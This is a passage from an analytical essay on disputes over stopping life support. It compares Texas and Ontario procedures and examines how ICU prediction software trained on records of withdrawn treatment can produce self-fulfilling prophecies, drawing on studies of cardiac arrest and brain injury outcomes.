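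The amended law also tells committees what to consider. They may not judge the patient's quality of life. When deciding whether treatment is medically inappropriate, they must ask whether it:

- would prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death
- would cause severe, irremediable pain that its benefits do not outweigh
- would seriously worsen other life-threatening problems without enough benefit to justify it
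- is consistent with the prevailing standard of care
- goes against the patient's clearly documented wishes.

This is an improvement on a law that gave no criteria, but it does not remove the disagreement about value. The three days the son wants also prolong the patient's dying. By listing that as a consideration, the legislature has given some support to the doctor's description of them.

### Ontario

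Ontario's law starts from the opposite presumption, that doctors need permission to stop treatment. Hassan Rasouli developed a brain infection after surgery in Toronto in 2010. His doctors concluded that he was permanently unconscious and proposed to remove the ventilator, but his wife, Parichehr Salasel, refused.

In *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that withdrawing life support counted as treatment under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, so the doctors needed consent from Rasouli's wife, his surrogate. If they believed she was not following the Act's rules for surrogates, they could apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal. By the time of the ruling, doctors had changed Rasouli's diagnosis to a minimally conscious state.

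Prince and colleagues describe this arrangement as Canadian, but the ruling interprets an Ontario statute and does not settle the law in other provinces.

The board checks whether the surrogate's decision follows two rules, not whether treatment is futile. If the patient expressed a relevant wish while capable, the surrogate must follow it. Otherwise the surrogate must decide in the patient's best interests, which include her values and beliefs as well as the likely effects of treatment. The board can replace a decision that breaks these rules, and either side can appeal to a court.

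| | Texas, since 2023 | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act to change the outcome if doctors and family disagree | The family, by finding another provider | The doctors, by applying to the board |
| Who decides | A committee in the hospital | An independent tribunal |
| Test | Medical inappropriateness, under listed considerations | The patient's wishes, then her best interests |
| Can a court review the merits? | Not under the statute's own procedure | Yes, on appeal |

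### Are hospital committees fair?

Truog supports a procedure for overriding families but thinks the original Texas version was badly flawed. Most members of a hospital ethics committee work at the hospital as doctors, nurses or other staff, and the one or two from outside are often grateful former patients. He doubts that they can act as an impartial court for families who do not share the medical world's values, though he does not question their motives. Over two years at Baylor, a Texas hospital group, the committee agreed with the doctors in 43 of 47 cases.

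A high rate of agreement does not show that the committee was biased, because doctors may bring only their clearest cases. Later figures suggest that few disputes ended with the hospital withdrawing treatment. Robert Fine, a Baylor doctor who defends the law, collected data from 16 large Texas hospitals, covering five years at 11 of them and two years at the others. Out of 974 ethics consultations about futility, the hospitals issued 65 letters agreeing that treatment should stop, and withdrew it in 27 cases. Another 22 patients died while waiting for a transfer. The data cannot show whether families in the other disputes agreed freely or gave in because they expected to lose.

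Prince and colleagues report a related criticism, that a committee only passes the decision from one set of doctors to another without providing any criteria for making it. The American Medical Association's ethics council replies that a fair hearing is the best available option when people cannot agree on a rule, and compares the process to a court. This comparison supports the critics as much as the council. Courts use fair procedures to settle uncertain facts, but they apply published laws that someone else wrote, whereas a committee with no criteria has to supply its own values.

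These procedures also burden some families more than others. Truog writes that futility disputes most often involve poor and marginalised families, many of whom have experienced or suspected a denial of care before. They have reason to doubt a doctor who says treatment will not help. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015), a summary of the five societies' statement, adds that patients can rarely choose their doctors and have little ability to seek treatment elsewhere. The option of appealing to a court is also of little use to families who cannot pay for a lawyer.

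Children's Hospital Boston, where Truog works, found a partial answer. Its policy lets doctors override a family after a committee review, but the family can first seek a court order, and the hospital offers to pay the legal costs of families who cannot afford them. Truog, who helped write the policy, says every case up to 2009 ended in agreement. Sometimes the doctors decided that overriding the family would do more harm than good, and some parents were relieved that someone else had taken responsibility for the decision. His account is encouraging, but the hospital kept no precise records from which to calculate a success rate.

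Others have suggested community committees with no ties to the hospital. Truog likes their independence but questions the need for what would be a second court system when the existing one has two centuries of experience. He points to the 1970s case of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose parents wanted doctors to stop her ventilator. The doctors refused, and he thinks an ethics committee might well have sided with them, whereas the court sided with the family. The American Medical Association's council prefers to keep disputes out of court because hospital hearings are quicker, cheaper and less distressing. Both positions have merit, and the 2015 procedure combines them by putting a hospital committee first and an outside appeal after it.

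In *Intractable Disagreements About Futility*, Lantos, who co-wrote the 2000 account of the futility movement, doubts that better language will help much. Lantos argues that doctors and families need more trust and emotional openness, and that doctors need to recognise how tragic the decision is. A procedure can support this trust by giving families a real hearing, but can't replace it.

### Where a flag could enter each procedure

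In the 2015 procedure, a flag would most naturally inform the second medical opinion and the committee. This could do more harm than good if the same flag has already influenced the first doctor. If the treating doctor, the second doctor and the committee all see the same flag and conclude that the patient cannot recover, their agreement may rest on a single estimate rather than three independent judgements. The second doctor should therefore examine the patient and reach an opinion before seeing the flag.

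The search for another hospital has a similar problem. The American Medical Association's council thinks that when no hospital will accept a patient, the request for treatment may offend most of the profession. Truog's explanation is that hospitals do not want to take on a case full of anger and conflict. If hospitals also screened transfers with the same software, 40 refusals might all result from one model's error.

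The shortened procedure for patients who are deteriorating quickly carries the greatest risk. It depends on the doctors' certainty, and a flag could increase that certainty when there is no time for a committee or an appeal. Dead-end discovery could also offer little help to the surgeon deciding whether to reoperate on the invented patient, because surgery is not among its 25 treatments.

In Texas, a flag would be relevant to whether treatment prolongs the process of dying. But the timetable makes a short-term forecast almost useless to the committee. If the software correctly predicts on Wednesday that the patient will die on Saturday, she will die before the seven days' notice of the meeting ends. The law requires treatment to continue during that time, so her son gets his three days regardless of how anyone values them. If she is still alive when the 25 days end, the forecast was wrong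 about when she would die, which is a reason to trust it less about whether she will recover.

In Ontario, the doctors would have to bring the flag to the board as evidence. It could help show what treatment would achieve, but the patient's wishes come first. If she had told her son that she wanted every possible hour, even a perfect forecast would not entitle him to ignore her. If she had refused life support with no hope of recovery, the forecast would matter a great deal, because the board would have to decide whether she had any hope of recovery.

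A family should also be able to see and challenge any flag that doctors use against its request. To do so, the family needs to know what the software predicts, which treatments it leaves out and how often it is wrong. The absence of a flag would be weak evidence for the family's case, since most of the patients who died in Fatemi and colleagues' test had no red flag even four hours before their records ended.

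These flags cannot address many of the hardest disputes. Dead-end discovery learned from records covering up to 72 hours, but Sun Hudson lived on a ventilator for nearly six months, and Hassan Rasouli was still alive three years after his operation. In both cases, the doctors already knew that treatment could keep the patient alive, and the dispute was about whether to continue it.

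## The view that a flag learned from records can make itself come true

Many disputes depend on the patient's chance of recovery, and even a fair committee relies on the doctors' estimate of it. Some critics argue that this estimate may partly result from earlier decisions to stop treatment. Suppose a flag appears for the invented patient, her son agrees to stopping treatment, and she dies within the hour. Her death counts as evidence that the flag was right, and developers may use her record to train the next version.

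Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this loop with a hypothetical case. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 patients like this one do not receive it, and they die. Developers retrain the model on records from those years, and the estimate falls to 0%. Doctors might have argued about a 9% chance, but 0% looks like proof that treatment is futile. If ECMO improved during those years, the records could not show it, because none of these patients received it.

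Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, lists four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself. Someone must believe it, someone must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must occur. When doctors turn off a ventilator that a patient needs, the last two conditions hold almost automatically. The first may also be easy to meet, because staff may accept a prediction on a monitor without examining how the software reached it.

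The loop can start without software, because doctors have always stopped treatment based on their own forecasts. A flag trained on records that include the resulting deaths, as dead-end discovery was, may partly predict which patients doctors will stop treating. But hospitals do not yet use flags for unavoidable death, so nobody has observed the whole loop with one. The case for this view rests on logic, mathematics and experience with older tests, especially those for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

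### A problem of knowledge and a problem of ethics

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a sound bank that collapses because a false rumour leads customers to withdraw their savings. Merton had in mind predictions that start out false. Wilkinson (2009), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care*, uses a wider definition that covers any prediction that makes the predicted outcome more likely. This suits intensive care better, because most patients who receive a poor prognosis have a real chance of dying anyway.

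Wilkinson separates a problem of knowledge from a problem of ethics. Doctors need to know how many patients would survive with full treatment, but the records show how many survived when doctors stopped treating some of them. The ethical problem is that patients who would have lived may die, and doctors may mislead families. Doctors might tell the parents of a baby due at 22 weeks that every previous baby born at that stage has died, without mentioning that staff did not try to keep many of those babies alive.

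A decision can be ethically right and still provide no evidence about the prognosis. If the invented patient had clearly refused long-term life support, her doctors would be right to stop the ventilator whatever her chances. But her death would not show that she would have died even if they had continued it.

### Why false positives disappear

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, concentrate on the problem of knowledge. They studied tests that predict whether a patient in a coma will recover, but the same reasoning applies to a flag:

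| | Patient would recover with treatment | Patient would not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, and doctors stop treatment | She dies, and the flag looks correct | She dies, and the flag looks correct |
| No flag, and doctors continue treatment | She recovers, as expected | She does not recover, and the error is visible |

When doctors withdraw treatment from every flagged patient, the records of those patients show no errors, however many of the flags were false positives. Mertens and colleagues point out that this also spoils the evidence from correct flags, because nobody can tell which flags were correct. They advise researchers to be wary of stating a precise false positive rate for any test when some of the patients died after treatment was withdrawn.

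Doctors may then become more pessimistic over time. If they continue treatment because a test was encouraging, and the patient is left permanently unconscious, they see the result and want to avoid repeating it. But they never find out when they have stopped treating a patient who would have recovered. Occasionally a patient recovers after treatment continues despite a poor prognosis, which makes doctors more careful, at least for a while.

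Researchers often fail to hide a new test's results from the treating doctors, and hiding them solves only part of the problem. The doctors will still stop treatment because of older tests, and the researchers will score the new test against the resulting deaths. If an older test wrongly predicts that some patients won't recover, a new test that makes the same mistakes will look accurate. Once hospitals adopt the new test, its errors enter the records, and software trained on those records learns to repeat them.

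### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

After introducing a model, hospitals often check it by measuring its AUC again. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that the AUC can rise because the model has led doctors to harm patients.

Their setting is deliberately simple. Each patient belongs to one of two groups, such as people with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours. A model predicts each group's chance of survival, and doctors treat only patients whose predicted chance is above a threshold. Two definitions follow:

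- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.
- A model is harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one.

"Self-fulfilling" here describes the model's accuracy across all patients, rather than the usual sense of a prediction that helps bring about a particular death.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is always self-fulfilling when doctors start using it to treat only the group with good prospects, provided the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group. If doctors previously treated everyone, the model is harmful exactly when the treatment was helping the group that lost it. The theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also requires some survivors and some deaths in each group, both before and after the change.

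So whenever doctors take an effective treatment away from the group with the worse forecast, more of those patients die and the AUC does not fall. Survival falls only in the group that the model already ranked lower, so the gap between the groups widens and the model's forecasts separate survivors from patients who die more clearly.

A high AUC on the old records does not prevent this, even if other hospitals have confirmed it. In the researchers' example, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who gain nothing and leaves out those who would benefit. Its forecasts were accurate, but it wrongly assumed that patients with the worst outlook had the least to gain.

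### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients all receive full treatment, and 70 survive in group A and 30 in group B. A model correctly identifies group B as having poor prospects. Doctors stop treating that group, and the number of survivors in it falls from 30 to 5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors in group B | 30 | 5 |
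| All survivors | 100 | 75 |
| All deaths | 100 | 125 |
| Share of survivors who were in group A | 70% | 93% |
| Share of deaths that were in group B | 70% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.85 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the two shares in the table. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) derived this formula in the proofs published with an earlier version of their paper. Before the change, the AUC is (0.70 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.70. Afterwards it is (0.933 + 0.76) / 2, or about 0.85. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, although 25 more patients in every 100 in group B had died.

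The theorem does not cover an ordinary ICU. Doctors there already treat some patients and not others before any model is in use, and most models use many measurements instead of dividing patients into two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. In their simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without unusually strong treatment effects, and some did so even when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. But their main conclusion, that good accuracy after deployment does not prove a model safe, needs only one realistic case in which the AUC rises while patients die needlessly. They note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI nevertheless concentrates on predictive performance.

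### What calibration can and cannot reveal

If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive. In the worked example, the model predicted 30% survival for group B but only 5% survived, so a calibration check would show the change that the AUC did not.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group of patients, doctors treat patients as they did before or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed outcomes.

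A futility model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is not necessarily useless. For example, every patient in a group might receive full treatment and die. If a model then predicts 0% survival and doctors stop treating later patients in the group, those patients will die too. The model is calibrated both times and has not changed survival, but it may have spared people weeks of painful treatment. A correct futility flag should behave this way, and the result would be good evidence for the flag, provided that the earlier patients really had received full treatment. If doctors had already been withdrawing treatment from that group, the model would stay calibrated simply because they continued.

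Retraining creates the same false reassurance. If developers respond to the poor calibration by lowering group B's predicted survival from 30% to 5%, the new model will be well calibrated and have an AUC of 0.85. It will pass both checks every year, while 25 of every 100 patients in group B continue to die when treatment would have saved them.

### When a self-fulfilling prophecy may be acceptable

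Wilkinson argues that doctors cannot avoid self-fulfilling prophecies if they ever stop treatment without being certain of the outcome, and that this does not make stopping wrong. Suppose patients with failure of several organs have a 1% chance of survival with continued treatment, after a long and unpleasant stay in hospital, and only 10% of families choose to continue. Survival in the whole group falls to 0.1%, so 10 out of 10,000 patients live instead of 100. Of the 9,000 patients whose treatment is stopped, 90 would have survived with it, and the other 8,910 are spared a longer death.

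Many people would accept that exchange if the patients' own values supported it. Wilkinson says a doctor who withdraws treatment on good evidence can be acting rightly even if the patient would have lived, because doctors have to act on what they know.

Wilkinson also shows how a patient's values could set the threshold. For example, a patient might give death after withdrawal a value of 0, survival without impairment 1, survival with severe impairment −0.5, and death after a long stay in hospital −0.3. If the last two outcomes each have a 10% chance, they contribute −0.08 to the expected value of continuing treatment. Continuing is then better than withdrawal only if the chance of survival without impairment is above 8%.

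This defence works for individual decisions, but it depends on knowing the chances with full treatment, which the loop hides. The retrained model puts group B's chance of survival at 5%. Assuming that survivors would have no impairment, this is below the 8% threshold and favours withdrawal. Their true chance with treatment is 30%, which strongly favours continuing. A family given the 5% figure by the hospital could reason perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

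Wilkinson recognises this and calls the problem of knowledge serious. The remedies include telling families whether a survival rate comes from patients who received full treatment, and separately following up patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis.

### Giving less weight to affected outcomes

Prince and colleagues accept that AI could make the loop worse by learning from the results of its own predictions. They suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Large databases might also let developers identify patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or continued treatment despite one. They argue that with these precautions, AI predictions might be no worse than doctors' own self-fulfilling ones, although the AI would have less data to learn from.

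Giving less weight to records of patients whose treatment was stopped reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose developers have 100 old records from group B, in which patients received full treatment and 30 survived, and 100 new ones, in which treatment was stopped and 5 survived. If every record counts equally, estimated survival is 17.5%. If each new record has a quarter of the weight, the estimate is 25%. The developers can recover the true figure of 30% only by discarding the new records, but then the model won't reflect any improvement in treatment since the old records ended.

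Developers could keep only the new patients whose treatment continued, but Wilkinson notes that these patients may be younger or fitter than the rest, and that their doctors may have agreed not to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Their survival could therefore be higher or lower than the whole group's would have been if everyone's treatment had continued.

The proposal also requires knowing which outcomes a prediction influenced. A hospital could record when a flag appeared, but would find it harder to tell whether the flag changed the doctor's mind. The weighting would also have to cover doctors' forecasts as well as the software's, because doctors' forecasts shaped the first set of training records. Otherwise, Prince and colleagues can promise at most that AI will repeat doctors' mistakes without adding to them, which weakens their argument that it would make futility decisions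 fairer.

Another remedy is to hide the model's scores for some patients, called a hold-out set, and retrain the model on those patients' records. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the problems of consent and honesty that this raises. Hiding an irreversibility flag seems easier to justify than hiding a proven alarm, since nobody has shown that the flag helps patients. A hold-out set would keep the software's influence out of the new records, but doctors would still sometimes stop treatment because of their own predictions.

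### Flags that prompt rescue

The developers of dead-end discovery want a flag to bring a doctor to the bedside while the patient can still recover. A flag used this way tends to make its own prediction false, because the predicted death does not happen if the doctor succeeds. Mertens observes that medical tests are normally meant to work this way. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a gene mutation linked to breast cancer may have her breasts removed to prevent the cancer.

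The reply is correct but incomplete. A flag that leads to effective treatment does not cause the death it predicts, but its success makes it look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe an alarm that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure remains stable, and the record contains a high-risk prediction with no event after it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, warns that people may then trust the model less.

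Returning to the two groups shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the model's mark on group B now leads doctors to add a treatment instead of stopping one:

| What doctors do for group B | Survival in group B | Change in deaths per 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 30% | None | 0.70 |
| Stop an effective treatment | 5% | 25 more | 0.85 |
| Add a treatment that works | 60% | 30 fewer | 0.55 |
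| Add a treatment that does harm | 20% | 10 more | 0.75 |

The alarm that saves 30 lives in every 100 has an AUC not much better than guessing, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain the disappointing results of a widely used sepsis model. But a model can also have a low AUC because it is bad, so developers should not treat poor accuracy as a sign of success.

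The last row of the table matters especially in sepsis, where too much fluid or vasopressor can injure a patient. A flag meant to prompt rescue could lead a worried doctor to raise a harmful dose, and if the patient then died, the death would seem to confirm the flag.

Retraining after withdrawal makes patients look more hopeless than they are, but retraining after a successful alarm makes them look safer and so undermines the alarm. If doctors save 60% of group B, a new model trained on those patients will predict a 60% chance of survival for the group. A hospital that raises the alarm only when the chance is below 50% will then stop raising it for group B, and if doctors stop adding the treatment as a result, survival will fall back to 30%.

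Developers also cannot ensure that doctors will respond to a flag by attempting a rescue. The same warning could lead one doctor to look for an untreated infection and another to call the family about withdrawing treatment. A warning that a dose is dangerous gives the doctor something to change, but a warning that the patient is already in a dead-end state implies that no treatment can help. Doctors who believe it have little reason to attempt a rescue that might prove it wrong.

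Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians get the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best test, but warn that it is expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also advise hospitals to measure how often clinicians act on a model's recommendations. For an irreversibility flag, researchers would need to record whether each warning led to more treatment or less, because in an average across all patients, lives saved by rescue treatment could offset deaths after treatment was withdrawn.

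## Could the patients whose treatment was stopped have lived?

A self-fulfilling prophecy causes deaths only if some of the patients whose doctors stopped treatment would have recovered with continued treatment. If all of them would have died anyway, their deaths have not biased the software. Whether any would have recovered is the main factual dispute between people who trust the flags and people who don't. Nobody can settle it for a single patient, so researchers have studied groups.

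The best evidence comes from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Their hearts are beating again, but their brains went without oxygen, and doctors must judge whether they will ever wake. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Clive, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used records from two large hospitals and found that nearly half of these patients died after life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn. Of those deaths, 42% came within 72 hours, although European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least that long before judging a patient's outlook.

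### What 38 experts thought

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), studied 2,391 adults who were comatose when they reached a Pittsburgh hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 left hospital still unresponsive or were brain-dead. The researchers classed the outcomes of the remaining 1,431 as uncertain because these patients died but might have recovered with further treatment.

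An international group of 38 specialists reviewed the uncertain cases by video, three or four specialists at a time. They looked at each patient's brain scans and brain-wave recordings and could question a presenter who had the full record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took 1,032 hours of the experts' time. The results depend heavily on what chance one counts as meaningful:

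| Chance of recovery | All experts put it lower | Experts disagreed | All experts put it at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.2% of cases | 47.9% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 26.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 12.9% | 1.3% |

In 64% of cases, at least one expert estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and Elmer and colleagues conclude that most of these patients were thought to have had some potential to recover. This summary is generous because it relies on the most optimistic of three or more opinions for each patient. The median estimate was below 1%. Patients with some chance of recovery could also still have died. Every expert gave 227 of the patients a chance of 1% or more. If each of those patients had had exactly a 1% chance, about two would have recovered.

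These figures are also opinions, and nobody can check them against what would have happened. The experts knew that the patients had died, which probably made them more pessimistic. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors who stop treatment never find out whether they were wrong. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did, perhaps because they knew the local practice better or shared their colleagues' pessimism.

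The researchers tested the experts' judgement by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts did well, and their lowest estimate for any of these patients was above 25%. But they saw information from the whole hospital stay, which may have included signs that the patient was waking up. The test therefore provides little evidence that experts can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance in someone who died on the third day.

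### From 26% to 86%

Without the experts' opinions, the Pittsburgh records leave the recovery rate almost completely open. If none of the 1,431 uncertain patients would have recovered with continued treatment, the rate for the whole group would have been

620 / 2,391 = 26%.

If all of them would have recovered, it would have been

(620 + 1,431) / 2,391 = 86%.

Neither extreme is believable, but we cannot rule out any figure in between from the records alone. Elmer and colleagues consider the range too wide to be useful. Even if we count as beyond recovery all 518 patients whose chance of recovery the experts unanimously put below 1%, the upper limit falls only to 64%.

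Most research avoids this problem by assuming that everyone who died after withdrawal would have done badly anyway. This gives a single figure of 26%, which is the lowest the records allow, not a measurement. The assumption holds only if every decision to stop treatment was correct, and a hospital that believed this would have little reason to want better predictions.

### Ten models that looked equally good

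Developers who train software on such records must decide how to handle patients whose outcomes are unknown. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tested how much that choice matters. A label is the outcome that software learns to predict, and labels are indeterminate when developers can fill in the missing ones in several ways but have no principled way to choose between them.

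The researchers used 2,676 patients from one US hospital who had been comatose after cardiac arrest. They knew the outcomes of 1,026. Doctors had stopped treating the other 1,650, and the researchers had expert estimates for most of these patients. They built ten models that differed only in how they handled the 1,650. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Handling of patients whose doctors stopped treatment | AUC where the outcome was known | Share of the 1,650 given a chance of 1% or less |
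|---|---|---|
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

All ten models had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927, so this standard measure could not distinguish them. But some doctors use a 1% chance of recovery to help decide whether to continue treatment. At that threshold, one model's predictions would have supported stopping treatment for half of these patients, and another's for almost none.

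For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), one model estimated the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another estimated it at above 10%. One patient's estimated chance was over 70% in one model and under 5% in another. Shifting one model's estimates up or down would not fix this, because the models also ranked patients differently. Seventy-four patients ranked in the bottom third in one model and the top third in another.

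Some of the spread comes from how the researchers converted the experts' ratings into numbers. They used the top of each range, so a "small chance", meaning 5% to 10%, became 10%. This made the estimates from the models based on expert opinion more optimistic. A different conversion would probably have narrowed the spread, but would have been just as arbitrary.

Dead-end discovery counts deaths after treatment withdrawal the same as other deaths, which is in effect the assumption in the first row of the table. Among the ten coma models, this assumption produced the most pessimistic predictions. Nobody has published the same comparison for dead-end discovery, though it would require only relabeling existing patient data and some computing time.

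One alternative is to treat a patient's outcome as unknown from the moment treatment stops, a method called censoring. If doctors turn off a ventilator on day four, the software learns only that the patient had not woken by then. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tried this with 1,254 patients at two centres in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*. The censored model had an AUC of 0.93 at the first centre and 0.83 at the second. A conventional model, which counted failure to wake after withdrawal as a true outcome, predicted systematically lower chances of waking for the patients whose doctors were most likely to stop treatment.

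Censoring therefore removes one source of pessimism, but it may make survival estimates too optimistic. It works only if the patients whose treatment continued had the same prospects as those with similar records whose treatment stopped. Doctors often stop treatment because of something that isn't in the data, such as how the patient responds to touch, and then the patients who remain have better prospects than those whose treatment stopped.

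Schoeffer and colleagues go further and suggest that software for these decisions should perhaps predict something researchers can check, instead of predicting recovery. It could predict how experts judged similar patients, for example, or whether they disagreed. A doctor who learned that experts usually disagree about patients like hers would have a good reason to wait. The Amsterdam system already does roughly this by predicting what share of doctors would stop treatment.

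### Where doctors do not stop treatment

Some hospitals rarely or never withdraw treatment from comatose patients, and their records contain what the Pittsburgh records lack. They have made it possible to test the signs of brain damage that European doctors use to predict a poor outcome. Under the current guideline, as issued by Resuscitation Council UK, a poor outcome is likely if a patient is still unconscious at 72 hours or later, sedatives and other drugs do not explain it, and at least two of these signs are present:

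- The pupils do not react to light and the eyes do not blink when touched.
- Nerve signals from the wrists do not reach the surface of the brain on either side.
- Brain-wave recordings show a severely abnormal pattern.
- The blood contains a high level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release.
- The patient has had continuous muscle jerks within the first 72 hours.
- A scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

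Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, tested the 2021 version of these signs on 1,717 patients. Doctors had stopped treatment for 497 of them, all from two international trials that allowed withdrawal, because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 1,220 came from South Korean and Italian studies with little or no withdrawal. The researchers calculated each patient's likelihood of withdrawal from factors such as age, the circumstances of the arrest and the number of signs. They paired patients who had a similar likelihood and the same number of signs, and compared them after six months. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities.

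| Matched pairs | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in controls | Alive but dependent after withdrawal | Alive but dependent in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, two or more signs (133) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Italy, two or more signs (69) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Korea, any number of signs (298) | 0.3% | 18% | 1% | 14% |
| Italy, any number of signs (166) | 0% | 26% | 1% | 22% |

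None of the 413 controls with two or more signs, matched or unmatched, had a good outcome. This is strong evidence in favour of the guideline. Doctors who stopped treatment in patients with two signs were very unlikely to have prevented anyone from making a good recovery.

The results are much more worrying for patients with fewer signs. In their abstract, Lagebrant and colleagues give the 0.3% and the 18–26% as results for this group, but the table behind the figures counts all matched patients, so the true contrast is larger. In the matched Korean group, none of the 150 controls with two or more signs did well, so all 55 good outcomes came from the other 148 controls, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for Italy gives 43 out of 94, or 46%.

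Those rates probably overstate the harm done by withdrawing treatment. Half of the withdrawals took place more than 143 hours after the arrest, so those patients had not recovered in nearly six days. The matching did not account for how long a patient had been unconscious, and some controls may have woken on day four or five, before doctors elsewhere would have stopped treatment. The trials and the control studies also differed in their patients and care. The researchers found no match for many of the patients whose treatment was stopped, especially those most likely to face withdrawal.

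Lagebrant and colleagues also matched all eligible patients, whether or not their doctors had stopped treatment, and 31–32% had a good outcome both in cohorts where doctors withdraw treatment and in cohorts where they don't. The rate might be lower where doctors withdraw treatment if this prevented many recoveries, but a smaller loss could go unnoticed. The researchers estimate that 17–18% of the patients whose treatment was stopped, about 88 people, would have recovered well. That is a loss of only three percentage points across all 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials, and slightly better care in the trials could have hidden it.

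### A poor outcome is not a dead end

Between 15% and 25% of the controls with two or more signs were alive after six months, all with severe disability. Doctors could predict with great confidence that patients with these signs would not regain independence, but the patients were not necessarily in a dead-end state, where death is unavoidable. All the matched patients with the same signs whose doctors stopped treatment died.

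Whether stopping was right for those patients depends on whether they would have wanted that life, which is a question of qualitative futility. The guideline therefore tells doctors to keep the assessment of prognosis separate from discussions about withdrawal, which should also cover the patient's preferences, age and other illnesses. A flag trained only on death and survival cannot distinguish a life the patient would have wanted from one they would not. Dead-end discovery would count a Korean patient who left hospital permanently unconscious as a recovery, with the same reward as one who walked out.

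The 2025 guideline also extends the two-sign test to people with milder injuries. According to *The neurological phoenix*, doctors should now consider a formal prognosis for anyone who does not obey commands at 72 hours, whereas the 2021 version covered only patients with much weaker responses. Patients with fewer than two signs still get no firm prediction, and the guideline advises doctors to keep observing them and test again.

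### Traumatic brain injury

Studies of severe head injuries suggest that doctors often stop treatment before they can know the outcome. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, Barber and colleagues, 2024) looked at 90 patients who died after withdrawal, half of them within 5.4 days of the injury. These patients came from a US research project. *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports that the researchers used the project's data on 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres to calculate how likely withdrawal was for each person.

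Sanders and colleagues matched 80 of the 90 to patients with a similar likelihood of withdrawal whose treatment had continued. Of the 56 matched patients they could follow for six months, 31 (55%) died. More than 30% of the survivors became at least partly independent. These figures suggest that a little over one in eight of the matched patients lived and regained some independence. The patients most likely to face withdrawal did worse, and those who became partly independent did so between six and 12 months. A study that stopped at six months or a model trained on hospital stays would have missed their recovery.

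A 2026 study at a single Pittsburgh centre followed more than 500 patients for up to two years. UPMC (2026), the hospital group where the researchers work, announced that more than one in three patients could have become partly independent if their treatment had continued. This is much more optimistic than the 2024 result. The longer follow-up may explain some of the difference, but some of the announcement's most striking figures describe only people who had already survived for months. For example, more than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by 24 months. That is good news for families at three months, but it can't be applied directly to a decision on day three, because many patients die in between.

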